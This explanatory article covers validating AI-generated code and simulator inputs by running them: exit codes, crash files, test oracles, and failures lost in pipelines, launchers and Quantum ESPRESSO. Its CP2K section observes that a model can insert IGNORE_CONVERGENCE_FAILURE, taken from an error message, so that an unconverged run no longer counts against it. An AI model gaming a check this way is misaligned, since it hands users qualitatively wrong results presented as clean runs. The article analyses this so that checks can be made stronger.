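# Running AI-generated code as a check on its correctness: exit codes, crash files and what a clean run shows

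## What does it mean to validate generated code by running it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write computer programs, input files for scientific simulators and configuration files for cloud services. Before any of these is used, a person or another program has to decide whether it is good enough, and the easiest way to decide is to run it. If the run ends normally, the generated program or file is used, but if it fails, the error message goes back to the model or to a programmer.

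People usually judge whether a run ended normally by its exit code and by whether it left a crash file. The exit code is a small integer that a finished process returns to the process that started it, and 0 conventionally means success. A crash file is a file or trace that a failed run leaves behind, such as a core dump (a copy of the process's memory), a Python traceback (the list of function calls that led to the error), or the file called CRASH that the materials-simulation package Quantum ESPRESSO writes. A clean run is one that meets the stated success criterion, most often exit code 0 and no reported error. Executability is the share of generated texts that run cleanly.

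Many people go no further than checking that the code runs without errors. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviews informal sources on "vibe coding", which means building software by prompting a model and reading little of the code it produces. Of the 132 instances of quality control it sorted, the most common practice, at 36 percent, was to skip tests and structured review and treat a run without errors as a proxy for quality. Manual testing or editing came next at 29 percent. These percentages reflect what practitioners chose to write about, so they are a poor guide to how common skipping is. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) uses self-reports from users of different backgrounds. About 45 percent of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before use, and the only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers.

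Researchers also equate a successful run with functional correctness. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) say this happens with four systems that generate code or input for physics simulations: MOOSEnger, MechAgents, MetaOpenFOAM and AutoFLUKA.

### What actually runs

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes a harness, a program that runs model-written Python scripts simulating mechanical systems and records the verdict. The harness first separates the Python from the surrounding prose in the model's answer. It then adds lines that redirect the solver's messages and make it possible to tell at which stage an error arose. Finally, it starts the script as a separate process with a hard time limit. Running the script separately protects the harness, because some scripts loop forever or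 create so many bodies that the simulation would take far too long. Others pass an impossible shape to the mesh generator Netgen, which can then end in a segmentation fault (a forced stop after a process accesses memory it isn't allowed to use).

When a model writes an input file, the computer executes an existing program, and the generated text is that program's data. According to the manual of LAMMPS, a simulator of the motion of atoms, the program reads its input script one line at a time, carries out each command immediately and exits when the script ends. It uses default values for whatever the script leaves out. If a script sets the time step to 0.5 femtoseconds and then starts two runs of 100 steps, both runs use 0.5. If the setting is moved between the two runs, the script is still legal, but it produces a different simulation because the first run uses the default of 1.0.

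Other simulators take a structured file. GEOS, which models fluid flow and rock deformation underground, reads XML files with roughly 275 possible element types and nearly 3,000 attributes, according to *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026). In MOOSE, a platform for solving physical equations numerically, each object named in the input file adds a term to those equations or a condition at the boundary, so choosing the objects amounts to choosing the physics. Song and colleagues therefore argue that a run can verify valid syntax and stable execution, but cannot determine whether the file encodes the equations the user meant.

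It is less clear what it means to run a configuration file. Terraform, for example, sets up cloud infrastructure from a file declaring what should exist. Such a file has no return value to compare with an expected answer, and Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, point out that simple test cases often cannot verify it. They distinguish technical validation, which checks whether Terraform can process the file, from intent validation, which checks whether the declared resources and their dependencies match what the user wanted. To keep their experiments away from real accounts, they ran Terraform against LocalStack, which emulates Amazon's cloud services on a local machine.

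A clean run shows less when a model wrote a LAMMPS script than when it wrote a Python program. With the Python program, the code that ran to the end is at least the code in doubt, whereas with the script it is mostly LAMMPS itself, which was not in question. The run shows that LAMMPS could get through the script.

### Test oracles and the crash-only check

Any verdict on a run needs a rule for telling right behaviour from wrong. Software testers call such a rule a test oracle, a term that William Howden introduced in 1978. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. In their formal version an oracle is a function D. It takes a record *a* of what went into the system and what the tester observed, and it returns true if that behaviour is acceptable and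 false if not. Beside it they set an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if

D(a) ⇒ G(a),

so that whatever passes really is right. It is complete if

G(a) ⇒ D(a),

so that whatever is right passes.

Testers can build an oracle from a formal specification, documentation or an earlier version of the program, but often they have none of these. Barr and colleagues call an oracle "implicit" if it relies only on general knowledge, such as the fact that segmentation faults are nearly always errors. The most important implicit oracle for generated code is a crash-only check, which reports crashes, uncaught exceptions and hangs, and nothing else.

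Running generated code is an appealing check because it needs no specification or knowledge of the subject and applies to nearly all programs, so one harness can test thousands of unrelated scripts. Checking the output against the right answer would require an expert to write down that answer for each script, and in simulation work it is often what the user wants to find out.

The check is standard in fuzzing, where a tool feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and monitors it for crashes. Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026), in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, note that this kind of oracle scales to long campaigns but can miss semantic errors that don't cause a crash. Fuzzing can tolerate this limitation because its aim is to find crashes, and a run without one just means that none was found. Accepting generated code because it ran treats the absence of a crash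 as evidence of correctness, although this is the result from which a crash-only check reveals the least.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) describes an oracle that passes every program on every test. This oracle is complete, since it never rejects a right answer, but it is worthless. The crash-only check differs from it only on runs that crash or hang.

A crash-only check can also raise false alarms, in which a run fails for some reason other than an error in the generated code. Barr and colleagues stress that implicit oracles are not universal, because behaviour that is abnormal in one system may be normal in another, and crashing can even be the desired behaviour in a system designed to find crashes. A false alarm also occurs when a harness kills a slow but sound simulation at its time limit.

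The opposite mistake is a silent failure, in which code runs cleanly but returns a wrong result. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The task is to sum all the odd elements in even positions of a list, and the paper shows a correct Python function and a wrong one that steps through the odd positions instead. Python counts positions from 0, so for the list [5, 8, 7, 1] the correct function returns 5 + 7 = 12 and the wrong one returns 1. Neither function crashes on a list of integers, so a check that looks only for crashes passes both. For the list [1, 1], they even return the same answer. The language model CodeLlama 7B gave the wrong function the higher probability.

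Ribeiro and colleagues define correctness as adherence to the given problem specification. In that sense, code is correct if it does what the request asked, as judged by some stated check. The check matters because the request may be only a sentence or two. Staats and colleagues use "specification" to mean the true requirements, as distinct from any document that tries to capture them.

### Termination and partial correctness

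Theorists distinguished termination from correctness decades before language models wrote code. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, call a program partially correct if it produces correct results whenever it terminates, and totally correct if it also terminates. A program that never terminates is therefore partially correct, because it never finishes with a wrong result.

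The standard notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P {Q} R for the statement that if P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q completes. Hoare's example divides x by y, both nonnegative integers, by repeated subtraction:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

With x = 7 and y = 2, subtracting 2 repeatedly takes the remainder r from 7 to 5, 3 and 1, and the quotient q ends at 3. Hoare proves, with no precondition on x and y, that when the program ends, r is smaller than y and x = r + y × q. If y is 0, the loop never ends, because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged and the condition 0 ≤ r always holds. The theorem is still true because it covers only runs that finish.

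The reverse is just as easy to build. Replacing the whole program with r := 0; q := 0 gives a version that terminates on every input, so a check that looks only for crashes always passes it. But for x = 7 and y = 2 the result is wrong, since 0 + 2 × 0 is not 7.

Hoare lists the ways a program can fail to terminate successfully: it can enter an infinite loop or exceed a limit on the range of numbers, the size of storage or the running time. Apart from ruling out infinite loops, he thought it probably better to prove partial correctness, meaning that the result is correct if the program finishes, and to rely on the implementation for a warning if it had to abandon execution. Someone who accepts code only because it ran without a warning has no proof that its result is correct.

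So one clean run shows that a program terminated on one input under the conditions of that run. It doesn't show what the program will do on other inputs. The division program, for example, finishes for y = 2 but loops for y = 0. Nor does a clean run show that the program met its specification on the input that ran, because nobody has compared the result with the specification. A simulation script often has no other inputs, so one full run covers its entire use, but the result is still unchecked. Taverniers and colleagues met an extreme example while developing a system that generates GEOS files. Regenerating a whole file to get rid of some warnings also removed the event that drove the solver, so GEOS terminated without taking a single time step.

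It is still reasonable to trust a program somewhat more after it runs without crashing, because many wrong programs crash. How much more is a question of probability that cannot be settled by logic alone.

### From parsing to proof

A clean run is one check among several. In rough order of what they demand:

1. Parsing reads the text against the grammar of its language and rejects, for example, an unclosed bracket.
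2. A schema check compares names and value types with those that the receiving program allows, as HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* does for Terraform files without contacting the cloud provider.
3. A short run starts the real program and stops it early; Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, cut generated LAMMPS simulations to 10 steps.
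4. A full run lets the program reach its own end and takes the verdict from the exit code, the crash file or both.
5. Checks on output examine the results for properties that any valid answer must have, such as conservation of mass.
6. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare what comes out with expected or reference answers.
7. A proof derives from the text of the program that its results meet a written specification for every permitted input.

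Some checks fall between these steps, and a later step does not always establish everything an earlier one does. LAMMPS's -skiprun option falls between parsing and a short run because it goes through the entire script for syntax errors but skips the simulations. A proof of partial correctness does not show that the program terminates, while a full run shows this for at least one input.

A check further down the list can also miss an error that a much simpler comparison would catch. Taverniers and colleagues describe a request to inject carbon dioxide at 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days and then monitor the site, without injection, until day 3,650. Generated files specified injection at 10 or 5 kilograms per second and never stopped it. The mass-balance check still passed, because it tests whether the stored mass rose by the amount injected and doesn't use the request. Comparing the rate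 in the file with the rate in the request reveals the error without running a simulation.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions for a model that verifies another model's work. They give a way to judge any check, which is to ask whether a wrong answer could also pass it. The first example of a check that is too weak is "It merely ran." Wrong code can clearly pass that check, so the open questions are more practical ones about what exit codes and crash files record, how often a clean run misleads, and what stronger checks add.

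## What does an exit code say, and who sets it?

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, a harness runs a generated script by asking the operating system to create a new process, called the child, with the harness as its parent. The child can finish by calling `exit` with a number or returning a number from its main function, or a signal can end it early. A signal is a short standard message that the operating system or another process sends to a running process, as happens in a segmentation fault. The operating system keeps a record of how the child ended until the parent collects it with a call such as `waitpid`.

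GNU, the project behind the C library and shell that most Linux systems use, distinguishes a program's exit status from a process's termination status. The exit status is the number the program passes to `exit`. The termination status also covers processes that ended before their program finished. A program killed by a signal doesn't set an exit code.

Whatever number the program chooses, the parent receives only its last eight bits, which is the remainder after division by 256:

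reported code = n mod 256

GNU therefore warns programmers not to use the number of errors as the exit status. Suppose a script checks a simulation's output and returns the number of errors it found. The parent receives the correct count up to 255, but with 256 errors it receives 0, as if the script had found none, and with 257 it receives 1. The mistake is easy to make in Python because `sys.exit(len(errors))` looks sensible and works in small tests. Windows keeps 32 bits of the number, so the same script would correctly report a failure with 256 errors.

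### Conventions

The operating system passes the number on without interpreting it. Whoever wrote the program decides what it means, and usually follows the convention that only 0 is success. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the shell Bash, explains that this convention is used so that success has one number and the many others can stand for different kinds of failure.

In Python, the interpreter returns 1 if an exception escapes from the script and 0 if the script reaches its end. A script that catches every exception, prints "simulation failed" and continues to its end therefore returns 0. So when a model writes a Python program, the code it writes also determines the exit code. When it writes an input file for a simulator, the exit code depends on what the simulator's developers decided to count as a failure.

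Some codes recur often enough to be worth knowing:

| Code | Who usually sets it | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program | General failure, such as an uncaught exception in Python; an ordinary result in some tools |
| 126 | The shell | The shell found the command but could not execute it |
| 127 | The shell | The shell could not find the command |
| 134 | The shell, as 128 + 6 | Signal SIGABRT: the program aborted itself, for example after a failed assertion in C |
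| 137 | The shell, as 128 + 9 | Signal SIGKILL: something outside the program killed it, often for exceeding a memory or time limit |
| 139 | The shell, as 128 + 11 | Signal SIGSEGV: a segmentation fault |

A generated script can cause a 127 by calling a command that doesn't exist. But if the simulator isn't installed on the test machine, every input will fail with 127, however good it is. A 137 is also ambiguous. A large but sound simulation that runs out of memory gets the same code as a script that allocates memory in an endless loop, and because no program can catch SIGKILL, the process can't write a message or clean up first. A program can catch SIGTERM (signal 15) and then exit with any code, including 0.

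When a signal kills a program, Bash and most other shells report 128 plus the signal number, so a segmentation fault (signal 11) becomes 139. This is only a shell convention. Python's `subprocess` module, which harnesses commonly use to start scripts, reports the same fault as −11. The shell ksh93 adds 256 instead, and if it uses the result as its own exit status, the number is truncated to eight bits, according to a report to the Austin Group, which maintains the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems. For SIGTERM (signal 15), the result is 271, and the parent receives 15. A harness that recognises crashes by looking for codes above 128 would misread both −11 and 15. It could also report a segmentation fault that never happened, because a program can return 139 itself. GNU asks programmers to reserve codes from 128 upwards for special purposes but acknowledges that not everyone does.

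### Non-zero codes that are not failures

Several everyday tools use the exit code to report a result. The comparison tool `diff` returns 0 if two files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 or more if an error occurred, such as failing to open one of them. If a harness uses `diff` to compare a program's output with a reference file, 1 means the output doesn't match, but 2 may only mean that the reference file is missing. A harness that treats all non-zero codes alike will mark the output as wrong in both cases.

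According to GNU's documentation, the search tool `grep` similarly returns 0 if a line matches, 1 if no line matches and 2 if an error occurs. In quiet mode, it returns 0 once a line matches, even if an error also occurred. A script that ends with `grep ERROR run.log` returns 0 when the log contains `ERROR` and 1 when it does not, so a check that treats 0 as success can easily get the verdict backwards.

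Terraform's `plan` command, which compares a configuration file with the existing infrastructure, normally returns 0 whether or not it finds something to change. With the option `-detailed-exitcode`, it returns 0 for no changes, 1 for an error and 2 for a successful plan that contains changes. For a newly generated file in an empty account, the command should return 2, since 0 would mean that the file defines nothing to create.

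A test run that found no tests can look like one in which every test passed. The Python test runner pytest returns 5 if it collects no tests. Python's built-in `unittest` has done the same since Python 3.12, but earlier versions reported zero tests, printed OK and returned 0. Both tools recognise tests by name by default, so a model that names its test functions `check_energy` instead of `test_energy` can produce a file in which no tests run.

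### How a failure gets lost on the way

A harness often starts the generated code or the simulator indirectly. It starts a shell script, which starts a launcher for parallel jobs, which starts the simulator. On a cluster, a scheduler starts the script. Each of these processes has its own exit code, and the harness receives only the exit code of the process it started directly.

The shortest way to lose a failure is a pipeline, in which the shell feeds the output of one command into the next. People often pipe a simulation into `tee`, which copies text to the screen and to a file at once. *The long way through Software Craftsmanship* (2015), a programming blog, demonstrates the problem with `tr`, a tool that replaces characters and fails if it gets no arguments:

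```
tr | tee log.txt
echo $?            # prints 0

set -o pipefail
tr | tee log.txt
echo $?            # prints 1
```

The special variable `$?` holds the exit code of the last command. In both cases `tr` prints an error message and fails with code 1, while `tee` receives no input and succeeds with code 0. According to GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines*, a pipeline normally returns the code of its last command, so the first `echo` prints the 0 from `tee`. With `pipefail` on, the pipeline returns the code of the rightmost command that failed, or 0 if none did, so the second `echo` prints the 1 from `tr`. A pipeline of three commands with codes 2, 1 and 0 would return 0 without `pipefail` and 1 with it, but not the 2 in either case.

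`pipefail` first appeared in ksh93 in 1998. Weeks, in *Add set -o pipefail*, proposed it for the POSIX standard, calling it indispensable for robust scripts, and the standard's maintainers accepted the proposal. The option is still off by default in Bash. One reason for caution is that it produces false alarms. In `simulator | head -n 20`, the command `head` prints twenty lines and quits. If the simulator then tries to write more, SIGPIPE (signal 13) terminates it, and with `pipefail` the pipeline returns 128 + 13 = 141, though nothing went wrong. Weeks recommends the option for pipelines in which every command should return 0, which isn't the case here.

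When the shell starts a pipeline in the background, it returns exit code 0 without waiting for the pipeline's commands to finish.

Failures in a script can go unreported in much the same way. By default, Bash continues after a command fails and returns the exit code of the last command it executed. If the simulation crashes on line 3 and line 4 is `echo "done"`, the script returns 0. Adding `set -e` makes Bash stop at the first failing command, but the Wooledge wiki's *Why doesn't set -e (or set -o errexit, or trap ERR) do what I expected?* lists cases where it doesn't work as intended. Inside a function, `local var=$(somecommand)` stores a command's output in a variable, and if the command fails, the script continues because `local` itself succeeded. `set -e` can also stop a script when nothing has gone wrong. The tool `expr` does arithmetic and returns 1 if the result is 0, so a script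 that uses it to compute 1 − 1 stops there.

Slurm, a widely used cluster scheduler, records a batch script's exit code as the job's exit code (*Job Exit Codes*, Slurm documentation). If the script runs a simulation and then copies the results to another folder, the job's code will usually show only whether the copying worked. One simple fix is to add `echo $? > status` directly after the line that runs the simulation, which saves the simulation's exit code to a file before a later command overwrites it.

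The saved exit code may come from the launcher instead of the simulation. Large simulations often run as many processes that communicate through MPI, a message-passing standard, and a launcher such as `mpirun` or `mpiexec` starts them. Byrne (2020), in *mpiexec does not propagate exit code*, reported that a version of `mpiexec` that came with Slurm returned 0 even when the command it ran simply exited with code 1. This `mpiexec` was a Perl wrapper that ran the real command and ignored its result. Slurm's developers merged Byrne's patch almost three years later, in June 2023. Until then, a harness that relied on the wrapper's exit code would have recorded failed simulations as clean runs.

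The lines that Byrne suggested show how easily a wrapper can return the wrong number. Perl returns the termination status as a single number, the exit code multiplied by 256 plus the number of any fatal signal, so an exit code of 1 arrives as 256. If the wrapper passed that on, truncation to eight bits would turn it into 0 again. Byrne's lines therefore divide by 256 first, by shifting the number eight bits to the right. This works for exit codes, but if SIGKILL ended the command that the wrapper started, the packed number would be 9, and the shift would turn it into 0.

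Launchers also add codes of their own. A user on the Quantum ESPRESSO forum asked what exit code 65 meant. The developer Paolo Giannozzi replied that the simulation program, `pw.x`, has no such code. Shenavar (2015), in *PW.X list of exit codes*, then concluded that the code had come from the launcher, `mpirun`.

Several of these problems can occur in one log. A log from Synchrotron SOLEIL (2023), a French research facility, covers a Quantum ESPRESSO calculation controlled by a Python script. The script failed to compute the density of electronic states because of an undefined variable, and printed a warning that it was ignoring the error. In the same log, `mpirun` reports that one process returned a non-zero code, without giving the code, and that process number 2 ended on signal 15. Signal 15 is SIGTERM, which a launcher usually sends to the remaining processes when it aborts a job, so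 someone who searched this log for a signal would probably find a consequence of the failure rather than its cause.

### Quantum ESPRESSO and the unconverged calculation

In the cases so far, the failing program has at least reported its failure. Developers decide whether a program does this at all, and Quantum ESPRESSO's developers changed their minds about whether theirs should.

The program `pw.x` calculates how electrons arrange themselves around a given set of atoms. It starts from a guess at the electron density, calculates the density that follows from it, mixes the two, and repeats this until the result changes by less than a set threshold. This is called the self-consistent field (SCF) cycle. If the user also wants to find the atoms' resting positions, an outer cycle moves the atoms and repeats the SCF calculation for each new arrangement. Either cycle can reach its maximum number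 of steps before it converges. The program has then run as instructed without crashing, but its last numbers are not a solution.

For years, `pw.x` had a separate code for each of these cases. Giannozzi (2016), in *What are the return vaules of quantum espresso under different circumstaces*, answered a user by quoting the list from the source code:

- 0: the calculation completed successfully
- 1: an error occurred
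- 2: the SCF cycle did not converge
- 3: the positions of the atoms did not converge
- 255: the user asked the program to stop, the program caught a signal, or the time limit ran out

The user wanted to restart jobs automatically when they ran out of time, and with this list a script could do that.

But the software that launched `pw.x` treated codes 2 and 3 as crashes. In the 2017 forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user's calculation on nickel ended with code 2, and the Python package that had started `pw.x` raised an exception. The suggested remedy was to allow up to 200 SCF steps. Another user, on version 6.8, saw the launcher report "Bad termination" with exit status 3. In *about relax-structure issue*, Giannozzi (2024) explained that the atomic positions had not converged and told the user to look at the output.

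The default had already changed in April 2023, when Giannozzi (2023), in *On popular demand. pw.x no longer returns a nonzero exit status*, altered the routine that ends a run. The routine now passes the code to the shell only if whoever compiles the program sets a special flag. The accompanying note gives no reason beyond popular demand, though complaints like these are a likely one. Quantum ESPRESSO's *2.4 Building with make*, in the guide for version 7.5.0, lists the corresponding option, `--enable-exit-status`, as off by default. An unconverged calculation therefore now returns 0 by default, but a bad input can still produce a non-zero code because the change did not affect the separate routine that stops the program after a serious error and writes the CRASH file.

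Suppose a model writes 100 input files, of which 80 converge and 20 run to the maximum number of SCF steps. Measured by exit code, executability is 80 percent with version 6.8 and 100 percent with a default build of version 7.5.0. A study that relies on exit codes should therefore report the simulator's version and how it was compiled.

Exit codes can also change between versions for less deliberate reasons. In *Exit code 1 despite no error in logs*, users of fMRIPrep, which prepares brain scans for analysis, report that version 23.2.1 returned 1 although it logged no errors for any subject. Version 24.0.1 returned 0, and they suspected that a warning about the version had caused the earlier 1. One user kept the results from the older version, which seems reasonable, but a harness would have rejected them because of the exit code.

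In CP2K, another program for simulating materials, a setting in the input file controls whether a run stops when its SCF cycle does not converge. The run stops by default, but the error message, which a user quotes in *SCF converges for outer circle but SCF does not converge in general*, gives the keyword that lets it continue, IGNORE_CONVERGENCE_FAILURE. With this keyword, CP2K prints a warning and goes on. CP2K's *How to make a SCF run converge* puts this under the heading "Danger" and warns that the results can be qualitatively wrong, with strange band structures and atoms that move wildly. A model that writes CP2K inputs can therefore use the keyword from the error message to prevent a stop that would have counted against it.

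### Why workflow managers define their own codes

Researchers who run thousands of calculations use workflow managers, programs that submit jobs to a cluster, track them and restart those that fail. AiiDA, which is common in materials science, checks the scheduler's queue until the job is gone, then fetches the output files and passes them to a parser, which reads them and assigns one of AiiDA's own codes. AiiDA does not rely on the exit code of `pw.x`. Its developers chose this design because not all programs use exit codes properly, and because one job script can run several programs.

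AiiDA stores these codes in its database, so they can exceed 255, and each comes with a message. AiiDA's tutorial *Error Handling* lists the codes for `pw.x`. Code 303 means that a required output file is missing, 312 that the main output is incomplete, 400 that the calculation ran out of time and 410 that the SCF cycle did not converge. Some are far more specific than any in the old list from `pw.x`. Code 501 means that the atoms settled but a final SCF calculation showed that the thresholds were exceeded. Code 710 flags an unconverged SCF cycle in a run whose input said that convergence was not required.

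The tutorial provokes a failure by limiting `pw.x` to 6 SCF steps. The parser finds that the cycle did not converge and assigns exit code 410. AiiDA responds by lowering the share of the new density mixed in at each step from 0.4 to 0.32 and restarting from where the first calculation stopped. The second calculation converges, and both it and the workflow get 0. The tutorial notes that the new mixing value was probably unnecessary, since the limit of 6 steps caused the failure. The workflow's 0 doesn't show that the first calculation failed, but AiiDA also keeps the exit code of each calculation.

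A more detailed code can still be a false alarm. In the forum thread *Handling PwCalculation Failures with Exit Code 305 or 312*, a user describes calculations that hardware problems had stopped. They ended with code 312 or with 305, the code for output files that the parser cannot read. AiiDA did not restart them automatically, so the user changed the workflow to detect these cases and relaunched them manually. Both codes correctly described the files, but neither showed whether the input or the machine had caused the failure.

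Reading the output catches the unconverged calculations that a default build of `pw.x` now reports as 0, so AiiDA's 0 is considerably better evidence than the program's own. But the parser can only detect problems that somebody has listed. If a model writes an input for silicon with the atoms 10 percent too far apart, the calculation may well converge, and AiiDA will then assign it a 0.

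## What do crash files and error messages reveal, and what do they leave out?

An exit code of 1 shows that something failed, but not what. A programmer has to look for the cause in the error messages and files the run left behind. A model in a repair loop also relies on this output, because the loop returns error messages to the model and asks for a new version of the code. What the messages and files contain depends on whether the operating system, the language's interpreter or the simulator detected the failure.

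When a signal such as a segmentation fault ends a process, Linux can save a core dump. CS50's *core*, a copy of the Linux manual page, explains that a programmer can open it in a debugger. The dump holds the process's memory, the processor's registers and the stack of unfinished function calls, so the debugger can show which function was running, which functions had called it and often the values of their variables. It is the fullest of these records, but it describes the program that the processor was executing. If a model-written Python script crashes the mesh generator Netgen, the dump mostly describes Netgen and the Python interpreter, and tracing the crash back to a line of the script takes some skill. Python's `faulthandler` module prints that line directly, but it is off by default.

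For an uncaught exception, Python prints a traceback with the file and line of each call, then the exception type and a message, but normally not the values of the variables. This is useful when a model wrote the program, because the model can change many of the listed lines. It is less useful if the script only starts another program. Naresh (2020), in *ASE*, posted a traceback from ASE, a Python library that can run Quantum ESPRESSO. The traceback ended in `CalculationFailed`, an exception that ASE raises after the simulator has failed. Another message in *ASE* contains the simulator's own output, which lists a segmentation fault, five bare memory addresses, and then a readable entry, line 22 of `test_input_file.f90`. A harness that keeps only the last line of the Python traceback loses all of this output.

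An uncaught exception in Java produces a stack trace much like Python's. If the Java virtual machine itself crashes, it writes a fatal error log, a text file whose name starts with `hs_err_pid`. The log contains the signal, the function that was running, the registers, the call stacks and the loaded libraries. Most faulty Java programs never cause such a crash, so the absence of this log is very little evidence that the code is correct.

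Quantum ESPRESSO's CRASH file contains far less than any of these. In *error_handler.f90* from version 6.7, a routine that finds a problem calls `errore` with a name, a message and a number. If the number is zero or negative, `errore` does nothing. Otherwise, it prints all three to the output, appends them to CRASH and stops the program with exit code 1. Only a build for parallel computing with MPI writes the file. A serial build prints the message and stops, so a harness that only looks for a CRASH file would accept every failed run of a serial build.

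### One CRASH file, line by line

Tang (2023), in *QE 7.1 pw2bgw run errors*, posted a CRASH file from a run on 1,024 processes. The program, `pw2bgw.x`, converts the results of `pw.x` for another package, BerkeleyGW. The file had two entries, and this is one of them with the rows of percent signs shortened:

```
%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%
     task #       660
     from diropn : error #         3
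     wrong record length
%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%%
```

- The percent signs separate the entries, since every process that calls `errore` appends its own.
- `task # 660` is the process that detected the error. MPI numbers processes from 0, and the number has nothing to do with a line of the input or an atom.
- `from diropn` gives the routine that called `errore`. This one opens files whose records all have the same length.
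- `error # 3` is the number that `diropn` passed on. It is not the exit code, which `errore` sets to 1 whatever the number.
- `wrong record length` is the message. The entry doesn't include the length, the name of the file that `diropn` was opening or the setting that determined the length.

The other entry is the same except that it comes from task 453. The remaining 1,022 processes left no entries, probably because `errore` aborts the whole job before they can write. According to a comment in the source code, only the first node writes to the normal output, so the file can still preserve errors from other nodes that the output lacks.

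### The distance between symptom and cause

Tang's first post said that the .xml file linking the two stages of the calculation was certainly correct. Zhenglu Li suggested trying a single process, and the run then failed with a different message, "wrong size for pwt", from a different routine. Li suspected an integer overflow and pointed to fixes that involved editing the source code or recompiling it. The next day Tang found that an accidental change to the .xml file had caused the failure.

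Both messages were accurate, but a program can report a bad value only where a programmer wrote a check for it. By then, the value may have passed through many routines, and the message describes the check that failed. In Tang's case, which check failed first depended partly on the number of processes.

Messages about input files are closer to the cause but often too general to identify it. Quantum ESPRESSO reads most of its settings from namelists, which are named blocks of variables. Reta, a computational chemist at the University of Manchester, posted a CRASH file with the message "reading inputph namelist". The namelist set six variables. The error probably came from `pseudo_dir`, which is valid in the input for `pw.x` but not in this namelist, but the message doesn't name it. Quantum ESPRESSO's developers list other causes of such an error in *frequent errors during execution*: a misspelled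 variable, a value of the wrong type, curly quotation marks, Windows line endings, comments that start with "#" instead of "!", and an empty file. They also write that the error number from `davcio`, the routine that reads from and writes to disk, means little more than that there was an error.

Crash files and error messages usually cover only the first error. In *failure in trying to compute U*, Conesa (2013) reports a CRASH file with the message "reading namelist system". The namelist `&system` contained three comments starting with "#", which probably caused the failure, and the next namelist, `&electrons`, contained three more. If Conesa had corrected only `&system`, the next run would probably have stopped at `&electrons` with what looked like a new problem. The number of messages also doesn't show the number of mistakes, because one mistake can produce many messages. Conesa's output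 repeated the same error once for every parallel process.

The end of a log can also be misleading. In a LAMMPS example from Materials Square, a commercial simulation platform, the last line is labelled "Last command:" and shows the `pair_coeff` command that LAMMPS was running. The line above it reports a non-existent atom type. Both point to the list of elements in the command, but Materials Square attributes the error to an invalid force-field file, the file that describes how the atoms interact. The useful clue is a warning printed before the error, that the number of global parameters in the file is 0. A harness that returns only the last two lines to a model would omit this warning. The model might then replace the elements or the file with something that LAMMPS accepts, whether or not it suits the material.

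A log can also contain an error message even though the run did not fail. Debian's *node21.html*, a copy of the official troubleshooting guide for `pw.x`, describes a case where the program prints "internal error: cannot bracket Ef" and continues. The energy levels are then correct, but the Fermi energy, which separates filled from empty levels, is not. Whether the run is usable depends on which of these the user needs, so neither rejecting every log that contains "error" nor ignoring the message is a reliable check.

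### Missing and outdated records

A missing crash file is weak evidence that nothing crashed. A process killed by SIGKILL cannot write one. Linux may also produce no core dump if the process lacks permission to write it or if the system's limit on core dump size is 0, a common default. However, the bug report *man 5 core incorrectly states circumstances in which a core is not produced* (2022) points out that systems that pipe dumps to another program, as those with systemd do, create them even when the limit is 0. These dumps usually go to a central store, so a harness that looks for a file called `core` in the working folder won't find them.

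Quantum ESPRESSO's CRASH file can be missing too. In the thread *Running efficiently on multiple nodes* (Karpati, 2020), Bradly Baer described a run of `pw.x` on 32 processes whose output stopped with no error message and no CRASH file. Karpati had once lost the end of a log because Quantum ESPRESSO had filled the disk, and asked whether the same had happened here. A full disk would explain why both the error message and the CRASH file were missing, since `errore` needs disk space to write the file. According to Debian's copy of the guide, crashes without any message are quite frequent in parallel runs and batch jobs, where the message can get lost or end up in an error file that nobody reads.

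Requiring a sign that the program finished is safer. In Quantum ESPRESSO 5.1, a routine in *environment.f90* closes a normal run and prints "JOB DONE." Baer's run would have failed a check for that line. But the routine prints it without examining any result, so the line shows only that the program reached that routine.

A crash file may also describe a failure from an earlier run. According to the same source code, Quantum ESPRESSO looks for an old CRASH file at start-up and deletes it. If it can't, it prints a remark and continues, and `errore` appends any new entries after the old ones. An old file also remains if the new run fails before Quantum ESPRESSO starts, for example because a library is missing, and the harness then reads the explanation of a different failure.

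Deleting old CRASH files can also erase evidence of a new failure. Suppose a script runs `pw.x` and then a second Quantum ESPRESSO program in the same folder. If `pw.x` fails and writes a CRASH file, the second program deletes it when it starts. Checking for the file after each program prevents this loss. Giving every run an empty folder prevents mix-ups between generated inputs.

### False alarms

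There can be a recent, accurate crash file even when the generated input is sound. The most common causes involve time, memory, software on the machine, access to outside services and tests with unstable results.

Timeouts are hard to interpret because a process killed at its limit looks the same whatever it was doing. When a `pw.x` run seems to do nothing, the troubleshooting guide lists three possible explanations: the program died on one processor while the others carried on, it hit a floating-point error and has produced invalid numbers since, or the calculation is taking longer than expected, which is the only case that is clearly a false alarm.

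A program that runs out of memory does not always print a message saying so. The guide lists requesting too much memory as one cause of segmentation faults, along with libraries built for other hardware and a faulty compiler. *QE–Phonopy supercell SCF crash (BAD TERMINATION)* (Amran H., December 2025) describes a job on 24 processes that stopped with only the launcher's "BAD TERMINATION" message. The calculation doubled the crystal's unit cell in each direction, giving eight times as many atoms, and the machine had 64 gigabytes of memory. Running out of memory is a plausible cause, but launchers print the same message for other failures, including unconverged calculations in older versions of `pw.x`.

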